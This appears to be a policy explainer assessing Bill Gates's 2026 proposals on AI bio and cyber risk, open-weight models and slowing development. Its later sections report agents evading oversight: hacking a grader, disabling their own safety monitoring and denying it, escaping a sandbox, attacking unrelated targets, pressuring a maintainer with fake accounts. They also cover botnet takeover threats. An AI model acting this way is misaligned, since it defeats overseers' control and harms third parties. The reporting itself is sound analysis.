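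The researchers pooled the tasks to get a more sensitive estimate and found that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further before failing. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group.

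This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into virologists in one summer. But the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, because only nine people completed the central tasks.

The result may also not hold for the models of late 2026. In the trial, the AI often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and newer models make fewer such mistakes. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. People with more practice might get more out of the same model.

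However, participants in the trial also had an easier task than a terrorist, who would have to find a laboratory, equipment and materials without attracting attention. And better test scores alone would not show that beginners now get substantial help. AI models already outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, The Decoder reported, yet Hong and colleagues found a wide gap between how well models answer questions and what beginners can do with them. Congress would learn more from repeating the trial with current models than from another written test.

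### Help for trained scientists

A trained scientist can already grow cells and can often tell when a model has recommended the wrong material. Two of the beginners' main obstacles would therefore matter much less, so the trial provides little evidence of how much AI helps trained scientists.

The known cases of misuse also point toward people with training. The bird flu case involved a researcher, and the toxin case involved work for a national programme. These cases do not prove that Claude made a large difference, since capable people might have managed without it, and many scientists study how bird flu adapts to mammals to prepare for a pandemic.

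Relatively few people have the skills to make a biological weapon, and very few of them want to. However, the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, which killed five people. If AI let one scientist do work that used to need a team, more people could attempt a serious attack, even if beginners gained nothing. This seems the most plausible version of Gates's worry, although it has had less public testing than the idea that AI could help beginners.

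### Designing something new

Gates's "worse than smallpox" remark concerns the design of new pathogens. AI can already design some viruses. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo, a family of AI models trained on genomes, to design new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Some worked when the researchers built them. Bacteriophages don't infect people, and it is much harder to design a virus that makes people ill and spreads between them.

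Anthropic has two thresholds for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

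OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework similarly distinguishes between helping novices create known threats and helping experts develop new ones. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the lower of these two levels as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

Gates's claim that AI has crossed a biological danger threshold is therefore better supported than his claim that small groups can already use it to design something worse than smallpox. Anthropic tested its model for this second ability and concluded that it fell short. The company's judgment of its own model isn't conclusive, but nobody has publicly shown otherwise.

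### Which models the law would cover

Gates's test, whether a model can design new molecules, would cover too much. Drug companies routinely design molecules, most of which could never cause an epidemic. General chatbots can also suggest new compounds, so the rule would probably cover every frontier model and a lot of ordinary research software.

The test would also cover too little. A less inventive model could help someone grow a known virus without designing anything, so it could fall outside the rule while still giving dangerous help. Anthropic's lower threshold is meant to cover that kind of help. A better law would name the dangerous abilities directly, including help with making both known and new pathogens.

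The same AI ability can help people develop medicines or weapons. A vaccine researcher may ask how a virus could change because the vaccine has to work against the changed version, and an attacker may ask the same question. Gates told NBC he wished it were easier to distinguish someone designing a drug from someone designing "a tool of bioterrorism".

Specialist biology tools need different rules from chatbots. Someone using a protein-design program may enter only a structure or a sequence, which gives a classifier little information about the user's purpose. Many of these tools can also run on a laboratory's own computers, where no outside company sees the requests or keeps logs.

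The builders of such tools can also limit training data or screen users. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. Geoff Ralston, a partner at the Safe AI Fund, wants AI companies with biology models to screen their users, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Letter to Prevent AI-Developed Biological Weapons*. Congress could require classifiers and logs for general models that companies run as a service, and user checks or limits on training data for the riskiest specialist tools. Requiring all of these measures for every model that can work with molecules would burden thousands of laboratories for little gain.

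### Privacy and the cost to science

Records of how people use AI would include patients' questions about their own illnesses, unpublished research and drug companies' trade secrets. Giving officials unrestricted access to these records would be a serious intrusion, and scientists might avoid useful tools if they thought the government was reading what they typed.

Banks are a partial precedent, since they keep records of transactions and report suspicious ones, but investigators generally need legal authority to see the rest. AI developers could treat their logs the same way, with a limit on how long they keep them and an outside check on how officials use them. These protections matter most for the broad version of the proposal, which covers all AI models and would produce records about hundreds of millions of people who never ask about pathogens.

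False alarms are a bigger problem for research. Gates told Klein that Anthropic has set the filters on its Mythos and Fable models too high, so that people asking about cancer end up with one of its smaller models. False alarms are hard to avoid when dangerous requests are rare. If one biology request in a million came from someone planning an attack, and a classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent requests, it would flag about 10,000 innocent requests for every dangerous one.

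How the model responds to a flag therefore matters a lot. If it refuses, 10,000 people lose an answer. If it answers the less dangerous questions and keeps a record for review, they lose some privacy but can continue their work. Monitoring can thus disrupt science less than blocking does, but a model still has to refuse the few questions whose answers would be dangerous in themselves, because a later review would come too late.

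Verified access would spare scientists many false alarms, but it would also loosen the filters for people with the skills to misuse the answers. A biodefence researcher like the one the FBI blamed for the anthrax attacks would probably pass any identity check. Verified users should get fewer refusals, but developers should still log what those users do.

### Getting around the monitoring

Attackers could use a model that nobody monitors, including one they have downloaded and altered. Monitoring commercial models will therefore mostly catch people who are careless, or who need the most capable models and cannot get them any other way. This still helps if the hardest parts of making a weapon require the best models, but it helps less as freely available models catch up.

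Bolt instead argues in the conservative outlet Townhall that the best defense against the danger Gates warns of is a competitive, free AI market. Better AI should help defenders develop vaccines and notice outbreaks. Gates partly agrees, since he asks for stronger biological defenses and an AI-based early-warning system in the seventh step of his letter.

But a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and delivered to billions of people, while a contagious virus spreads by itself. Private companies also have little reason to spend heavily on defenses against an attack that may never come, especially when people who don't pay would benefit too. Competition may produce the tools for biodefense, but governments will probably have to pay for much of it.

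### Laboratory skill as the bottleneck

Panjabi agrees with Gates that AI has crossed a line, but thinks the line concerns design. Someone with a design still needs synthesized DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and AI has not yet removed those barriers. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports this, since most participants failed even with a laboratory and leading AI models.

It would be a mistake to conclude that governments can ignore AI models until the barriers fall. Panjabi wants them to agree in advance on what they will treat as a warning and how they will respond. He did this in the White House in 2023, when H5N1 infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. His team had already settled on sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. Hospital data did not show an unusual number of cases, so he advised against alerting the president. For AI and biology, he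 proposes three warnings:

| What officials would watch for | What Panjabi wants done |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgment | Independent evaluators test models before deployment |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA maker, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers of biological design tools add watermarks and ways to trace what the tools produce |
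| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | DNA makers, laboratories that customers operate remotely, and makers of benchtop DNA synthesizers screen more widely |

This improves on Gates's proposal because it says what should happen when the danger grows. But it would make little sense for all of these measures to wait for the warnings. Officials cannot notice an AI-generated sequence in a DNA order unless somebody is already checking orders and can recognize such a sequence.

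### Screening DNA orders

There is a strong case for putting DNA screening ahead of Gates's monitoring scheme. Screening works whichever AI model an attacker uses, including a downloaded one, and doesn't require anyone to read chatbot conversations. Many DNA makers already screen orders voluntarily, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

The industry that Gates criticizes supports a legal requirement for screening. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among those who asked Congress for better safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported. Their open letter calls for uniform rules for all manufacturers and for records that let investigators trace orders. It describes screening as one of the most effective and least restrictive measures. Senator Jon Ossoff followed up with an inquiry to the White House science office, and his office announced the inquiry in *Sen. Ossoff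 Raising Concerns About Bioterrorism & Biosafety Associated with Artificial Intelligence*.

In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI protein-design tools could produce potentially dangerous sequences that slipped past companies' screening software. A proposal published by Harvard's Belfer Center would address this with a central AI system that predicts how an ordered sequence might affect human cells, so that it could flag even sequences that did not closely resemble a known threat. The proposal would cover all orders longer than 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA and RNA), require sellers to report customers who fail a legitimacy check, and license sensitive laboratory equipment.

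A more modest bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, is already before the Senate. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced it early in 2026. It would require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders and customers, with exemptions for clearly harmless products. According to Panjabi, as of October the bill had not advanced since January.

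## Restricting powerful models that anyone can copy

Monitoring works only when someone other than the user runs the model, so it fails once a developer publishes the model's parameters, or weights. In his December letter, Gates therefore asks Congress to limit which models developers may publish.

Developers could still publish models for anyone to copy if the models' coding and biology abilities fall below a set level. Models above that level could still be free and customizable, but only on a monitored platform that checks users' customizations. This plan is narrower than the one Gates described in September. Constantin reported then that Gates wanted open models in general to run on platforms where governments can check that the safeguards are still in place. The threshold makes the plan easier to defend because most small models would stay unrestricted, but the plan's effect would depend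 almost entirely on where Congress sets it.

### How a monitored platform would work

Gates does not specify who would run the platforms. Cloud computing companies are the obvious candidates because they own the hardware, but a developer, a university or a public agency could also run them.

Suppose a hospital wants a model that summarizes its records in a particular format. It would upload examples, and the platform would train a customized copy on them, test whether the copy still refused dangerous requests, and run it for the hospital over the internet. The hospital could change the copy again but not download it. AI companies have customized closed models for customers in roughly this way for years. Gates would extend the arrangement to free models and let governments inspect it.

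Nobody can test a customized model on every dangerous request, so some bad customizations would get through. But a platform has protections that a downloaded model lacks. It can run a separate classifier that customization does not affect, and it can watch how an account behaves over time. OpenAI refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that it considers risky, and monitors them more closely. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still succeeded, so a platform would also have to investigate suspicious users.

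The threshold is harder to design. Regulators would do better to test directly whether a model can break into a network or find unknown flaws in software than to measure its general coding ability. Most programming has nothing to do with hacking, and a good free programming model is useful to millions of people. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be too dangerous to publish, because a user who downloads the weights can turn off its safeguards. Regulators would therefore have to run the tests with the safeguards off.

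People who use models above the threshold could no longer work offline or keep their data entirely on their own machines. The host could raise its prices, retire a model or close an account. Researchers who study what happens inside a model would need the platform to build tools for them, whereas today they can open the files themselves.

### The same skill for attack and defense

In October Gates named cyberattacks as the most imminent AI threat. His immediate concern was "bad people" using existing systems without safeguards, according to a report from the news agency AFP in Digital Journal, *Bill Gates warns cyberattacks most imminent AI threat* (2026).

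Software companies want AI models to find flaws in their code so that they can fix them, but attackers want to use the same models to find those flaws and exploit them first. AI developers cannot easily train a model to be good at only one of these jobs, because the hard part of both is noticing the flaw.

An experiment with the web browser Firefox illustrates the problem. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a security fix can appear in the published code before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of research on how far such models have advanced, includes an October test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000, which an ordinary criminal gang could afford. The researchers attacked no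 real users.

If a hosted model turned out to be this useful to criminals, the host could tighten its filters or take it offline, as Anthropic did with its own models in June. A company can usually reverse a mistake in releasing a closed model, but nobody can recall published weights, which is the best argument for treating open models differently.

### What the UK's hardest test found

The strongest recent evidence about AI hacking comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a newer version later succeeded in six, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves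 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and unlike The Last Ones it contains no deliberate weak route for the model to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

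| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

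Some of the conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the range had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended, so although they had no login details, they began roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. The network was smaller than most corporate ones, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access.

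The institute also switched off the models' safeguards, and it stresses that the results do not reflect public use. This caveat is important for OpenAI's customers, but it would hardly apply to a model with published weights, because an attacker could run that model without safeguards. The test therefore shows fairly well what an attacker could do with a downloadable model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, at least against an unmonitored network.

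Real software can still be harder. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39 percent success rate on hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category, Elite.

### How far behind open models are

Only closed models have beaten Zero Energy so far, so the danger from open ones depends partly on how quickly they catch up. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on a combined measure of general ability. In October, it estimated that the gap in cyber abilities was six to seven months.

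If the cyber gap holds, open models should by now be about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview was in April, when it alarmed the White House and led to the June executive order. An open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, would arrive in May or June 2027, soon after Gates's 100 days for Congress end in April 2027. These dates are rough because the gap could easily grow or shrink, but they show that Congress has little time to pass a law before the models it is meant to cover appear.

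Open models can be large and expensive to run. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that it ranked third on an independent index of general ability, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most criminals who wanted to run it privately would have to rent powerful machines, and the rental companies could check their customers' identities. But this obstacle will shrink as hardware improves and developers fit more ability into smaller models.

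### Attacks that used AI

Gates says attackers already use altered Chinese open models. The public evidence supports part of this claim.

Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025 that hackers had sent officials malware that used an AI model to write its commands. The team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence group. The model was Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The hackers apparently used the ordinary version, and they reached it through a hosting service instead of running their own copy. A hosting service that monitored usage might have detected the malware's requests and blocked them.

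Attackers have used closed models more ambitiously. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool Claude Code against about 30 organizations. A few of the intrusions succeeded, and Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The company discovered the campaign, banned the accounts and warned the victims. Monitoring did not prevent the attack, but without it the public would probably never have learned that AI was involved.

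This also makes Gates's claim hard to check. Developers have no logs of what people do with altered models on private machines, and investigators who find stolen data usually cannot tell which model, if any, helped the thief. At least some criminals very likely use altered Chinese models, because they are so easy to obtain. But these cases do not show that such models are a major source of attacks today.

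In a December Fortune article, Pringle (2026) lists several large hacks from this autumn, including a $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which the company blamed on North Korean agents. Nothing in the article indicates that the thieves used AI. Gates's forecast of a significant cyberattack in the news every week could therefore come true without proving much about AI.

### The case for open models

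On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organizations published a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. OpenAI added its name later, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*. By 3 August, more than 270 organizations had signed, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

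The signatories have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, while companies that sell access to closed models lose business to free ones. Gates disagrees with Microsoft here, although its cloud business could also earn money from hosting monitored platforms. But the letter's arguments about access, security and users' control of their own systems do not depend on who signed it.

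Independent research may be the hardest benefit to replace. Outside scientists can examine an open model's internal workings, repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same model, and publish results that its developer dislikes. Epoch AI could test how well GLM 5.3 turned fixes into attacks without needing permission from a closed company. A monitored platform could offer researchers deeper access, but its filters might block experiments that would reveal a danger, and the host might change or retire the model before anyone could check the results.

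Open models also keep prices down, because firms that sell closed models have to compete with good ones that companies can download. A monitored platform with free models would preserve some of this competition, but somebody would have to pay for the computers that run them, and a few large hosts could end up controlling access.

A hospital or law firm can use a local model without sending confidential records outside the building. A government can keep using a model it has downloaded even if its relations with the United States worsen. Foreign governments have had good reason to care about this since June, when American export controls took two of Anthropic's models away from users everywhere. Gates himself wants AI to serve farmers and clinics in poor countries, where internet connections are often too unreliable for them to depend on a model hosted abroad.

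People who defend against cyberattacks perhaps have the most direct claim to models that anyone can copy. Security teams need to ask how attacks work, and closed models often refuse to answer. OpenAI offers approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 with fewer refusals, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may struggle to get approval. Gates expects AI to monitor power grids and financial systems for attacks, and he told the Axios summit that shutting off such AI systems could disable the country's cyber defenses (Bragg, 2026, *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality*). A power company might reasonably not want its defense to depend on an outside host that could close its account.

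OpenAI makes a similar case while asking Congress to require testing of frontier models. It argues that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and that most open models compete on cost, control and speed, not at the frontier. This fits Gates's threshold. If the limits applied only to models that can break into Zero Energy, a hospital could still download plenty of others capable of summarizing its records.

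But this answer gets weaker over time. If the threshold stays fixed while open models keep improving, it could cover most new leading open models by mid-2027. Users could keep the older models, but defenders would be using them against attackers with newer ones. Any law should therefore give security teams and researchers a quick way to get approval for stronger models, including copies they can run in their own secured facilities.

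*An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) proposes the reverse of Gates's plan. Gold, a software engineer, wants a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. He argues that this would slow AI development, presumably because a company would have less reason to spend billions on a model that its rivals could immediately copy. That may be right about the incentives, but under this law OpenAI would have had to publish the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and anyone with suitable hardware could now run it without safeguards.

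### Enforcing the limit

An American law could stop American companies from publishing the weights of powerful models, but it could do nothing about the copies of Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 that people have already downloaded. These models may also become more dangerous as programmers write better software for running them as autonomous agents. The plan can only slow the growth of attackers' capabilities by preventing them from getting later, stronger models.

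It may not do even that unless Chinese companies comply, because they publish the best open-weight models. Congress could forbid American businesses to use or host unapproved Chinese models, but this would mostly affect people who obey the law, since a criminal could download the files from a server abroad. American developers would have to keep their most capable open models on monitored platforms while their Chinese competitors gave theirs away. The proposal therefore depends heavily on China imposing a similar limit, which Gates seeks through international agreement.

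Thieves could also steal the weights from a platform, and each additional host gives them another target. Zero Energy is an uncomfortable precedent because it represents a company with valuable research to protect. Hosts would need far better security than an ordinary cloud service has. This requirement favors a few large hosts, which adds to the worry about competition. A rival could also train its own model on a hosted model's answers without stealing anything, a technique called distillation. Platforms can look for customers who collect answers on a huge scale, but cannot reliably catch all of them.

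The threshold will become outdated. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell by about 60 percent between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If that continues, an ability that only the largest models have today will soon appear in much smaller ones, which is another reason to test abilities directly instead of measuring the training run. But a test can underestimate a model's abilities. According to Thesis9, the institute conceded that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. A regulator who allowed its release because of those failures could not reverse the decision. Regulators should therefore set the threshold some way below the level they fear and review it every few months.

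If the concern is a model's cyber abilities, the restriction could be temporary. A new model would stay on monitored platforms for perhaps six months while defenders used it to find and repair flaws, and the developer could publish the weights once the most important systems were safer. This would preserve much of the value of open models, and it would put American developers at less of a disadvantage than a permanent restriction if Chinese companies refused to wait. But repairs often take longer than six months, especially in hospitals and factories with old equipment, so regulators would have to check whether defenders had caught up. A delay would help much less with biology, because a software update can't protect people from a new virus.

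## Slowing development and keeping control of AI systems

Slowing development would change what AI companies build next, whereas testing, monitoring and limits on open models mostly concern AI they have already built. In his August essay, Gates wrote that he "would likely support" a credible plan to slow AI advances worldwide, but he did not expect to see one. His reason was that geopolitical and economic incentives "are pushing too hard to go full speed ahead", as quoted in a CNN report carried by the Colorado station KRDO.

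Gates wants more time for several reasons besides the risk of losing control. He wrote that the people who most need time to prepare for AI have the least, and gave the example of an accounting worker whose employer replaces them with a bot.

Gates used to oppose slowing AI development. In April 2023 he rejected a proposed pause that Elon Musk supported (Pringle, 2023, *‘It won’t solve the challenges’*). A month later he argued that the "good guys" needed strong AI and that stopping them would guarantee they did not get it (Fortune, 2023). This is a good argument against a pause that only careful developers would observe, but it has much less force against a worldwide plan that also binds reckless ones, which is the only kind he now says he would support.

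### Why nobody wants to slow down first

If two companies with equally good models both slow down, each has more time for safety work and neither loses customers to the other. If only one slows down, it loses customers and investors, and its rival builds the dangerous model anyway. A company may therefore sincerely want a slower pace and still go at full speed. Governments have the same problem, with military power at stake as well as money.

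How hard this is to fix depends on what a company would do if it knew its rival was slowing down. If it would slow down too, the situation is what game theorists call an assurance game, and reliable information about the rival is enough to solve it. If it would try to pull ahead, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement needs penalties to hold.

AI companies have recently talked as if they were in an assurance game. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta wanted the US government to have tools for slowing AI if necessary. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September, 17 days after Gates published his essay.

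But a company that intended to keep racing could have endorsed a slower pace too, because the statement cost nothing. A credible plan has to work even if some of the participants are insincere. It would need to:

- cover every developer near the frontier, including the Chinese ones;
- limit something that outsiders can measure;
- give somebody enough access to check;
- make cheating cost more than it gains;
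- set out what developers should do with the extra time, and when they may speed up again.

Gates has not offered such a plan. In *Guest essay*, he asks the countries that host the leading developers to start meeting now and agree on shared norms, before competition makes cooperation harder. That could be a first step, but norms without checks would help only in an assurance game, where each country prefers to cooperate as long as the others do.

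### Whether Gates contradicts himself on loss of control

In August, Gates told GeekWire that he had expected a lack of control to be "many years from now", but that "we're seeing lack of control" already. *Bill Gates calls for government safeguards on AI development* (Tilo, 2026) reported that a month later he told NBC there was no current risk of AI systems "getting completely out of control". He said the urgent danger was "bad people using AI, not the AI going off on its own".

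He seems to have kept that order in December. At the Axios summit he warned about cyberattacks, and in his letter to Congress he asked for cooperation with China on cyber and biological risks, Fried reported. But he also included loss of control among the dangers developers should test for.

Gates's statements are compatible if "lack of control" in August meant an AI system doing something its developers had not intended, and "completely out of control" in September meant a system that nobody could stop. Unintended behavior has happened, but no AI system has yet been impossible to stop. His August essay supports this reading, because it says only that more powerful models "could" begin to act against human interests. Still, he told GeekWire that the world was crossing the loss-of-control threshold along with the other four, and anyone who heard only that interview would think he was more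 worried than he sounded on NBC.

His ranking has a weakness, because a danger that arrives later may still need work now if preparation takes a long time. Gates makes this argument about jobs, saying that waiting until people are out of work would be too late. Researchers do not yet know how to make a very capable model reliably do what its developers intend, and no law can produce that knowledge on short notice.

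Loss of control may not arrive much later than the misuse that Gates puts first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027 if counted from September 2026, a misaligned group of AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He may well be wrong about the date, but if he is right, loss of control is nearly as urgent as misuse.

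### What AI agents did in 2026

The incident that most alarmed Amodei involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is apparently the hack that OpenAI disclosed in July. By his account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Some agents sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed. The agents also tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored their performance.

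That last detail suggests a fairly ordinary cause. Developers train agents by rewarding high scores, and an agent that learns to pursue the score may cheat to get it, even without any wish for power or freedom. This is not very reassuring, because an agent that breaks into computers to raise its score does as much damage as one acting out of malice. Nobody was hurt in the incident, and the economic damage was minimal.

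The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar experience in July while testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

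The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had attacked. To check whether it had thought the target was part of the test, the researchers told it that the target was a real and unrelated person, but it attacked just as often. When they asked it separately whether such an attack would be harmful, it often said yes. Ignorance therefore does not explain the behavior very well, and better instructions might not prevent it.

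The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and given it internet access, so the test does not show how often the public version would do this. It also doesn't show that the model would resist being shut down. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they more often produced text saying they were being tested. The lower attack rate may therefore reflect better behavior or a better ability to recognize tests.

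By 16 October, OpenAI had published a larger collection of 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

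These cases show that the problem occurs in practice as well as in laboratory tests, but not how common it is. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and whether 19 is a tiny or a worrying share of the total depends on how many agents it runs. A company that disclosed nothing would look safer than OpenAI, which is a good argument for the compulsory incident reports Gates wants.

Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October matter more for Gates's proposals than the others. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

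Gates told NBC that the monitoring that catches bad people using AI is "exactly the monitoring you want to see" if an AI system starts doing harm by itself. He is right that the same logs can help with both. But an agent working inside an AI company can sometimes reach the company's monitoring system, which a criminal using a chatbot over the internet normally cannot do. So the monitoring would have to run on systems that the agents cannot change. It would also have to cover the companies' internal tests.

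### Why an off switch is not enough

Gates thinks an off switch is of little use without monitoring to show when a model is doing harm, though he does not object to having one. According to Osmonbekov, Gates told NBC that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, so for now a developer can easily turn its model off. Knowing when to do so is harder, and the Australian case shows that months can pass before the victims of an agent's mistake hear about it.

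Amodei worries about a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that outsiders control. If he is right, copies of an AI system could soon spread across such a network, where they would be easy to notice but nobody could switch them all off. An off switch is most useful when a system does visible harm but still runs only on its developer's machines.

Turning off a widely used model would also do harm. Gates has pointed out that shutting down the AI systems that guard computer networks would leave the country open to attack. Regulators could reduce the harm by requiring operators of power grids and hospitals to keep a fallback, such as an older model or a manual procedure, and to practise using it.

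### When the companies stopped training

Both leading companies have paused training because of safety problems. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that OpenAI paused training in September after a model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and reached the internet. It was OpenAI's second pause in less than three months. Anthropic temporarily stopped training some unreleased models after learning what Mythos 5 had done in the UK test.

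Anthropic then went further, though no new incident had prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft.

These pauses are evidence against Gates's August complaint that companies continue at full speed whatever happens. They also show that stopping is technically easy and that a company can survive it. But each company decided for itself when a problem was serious enough to pause and when it was safe to resume, and its competitors were free to continue. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

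Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei had previously called for 60 days, and he acknowledged the difference. The shorter wait may be roughly the longest the company thinks it can accept while its rivals have no such rule, which would be an example of a collective-action problem.

### Three plans for a slower pace

By December, Congress and the industry had at least three proposals to consider:

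| Proposal | What it would limit | How anyone would check | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The speed at which companies improve their models, especially by using AI to build better AI | Outside evaluators work inside each company | Federal law, with some steps that Anthropic has already taken voluntarily |
| Altman and Brockman | How far AI may exceed human ability | Companies compare their models on a shared measure | An agreement among AI companies |
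| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits | A new federal department, presumably | A federal ban and a pause on advanced development |

#### Amodei's speed limits

Amodei's case rests mostly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. He says this has made AI advance "drastically faster" since the summer, and that it could exceed people's ability to understand and control the results. His company is one of the few with the internal data to know, but outsiders cannot easily check the claim, and the company also benefits commercially from a reputation for rapidly improving AI.

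His September plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's, who would report incidents and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Some of this would need government help, probably because antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to hold back products. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

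The embedded evaluators are the most useful part. They would see training and internal use, which a test just before release misses, and they could confirm to one company that another was slowing down. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Unlike bank supervisors, who answer to the government, evaluators invited by a company work there only as long as it lets them. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators voluntarily, but Amodei wants governments to require other companies to do the same, which would largely remove this weakness.

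In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and pacing the frontier in general. He still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

A waiting period is a sensible speed limit because it restrains fast development more than slow development. If a company needed two months to build each new model, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by less than a quarter. If AI shortened the work to two weeks, the same wait would cut the pace in half. Companies could weaken the rule by making many small updates and calling none of them a new model, so a law would have to define "new model" carefully.

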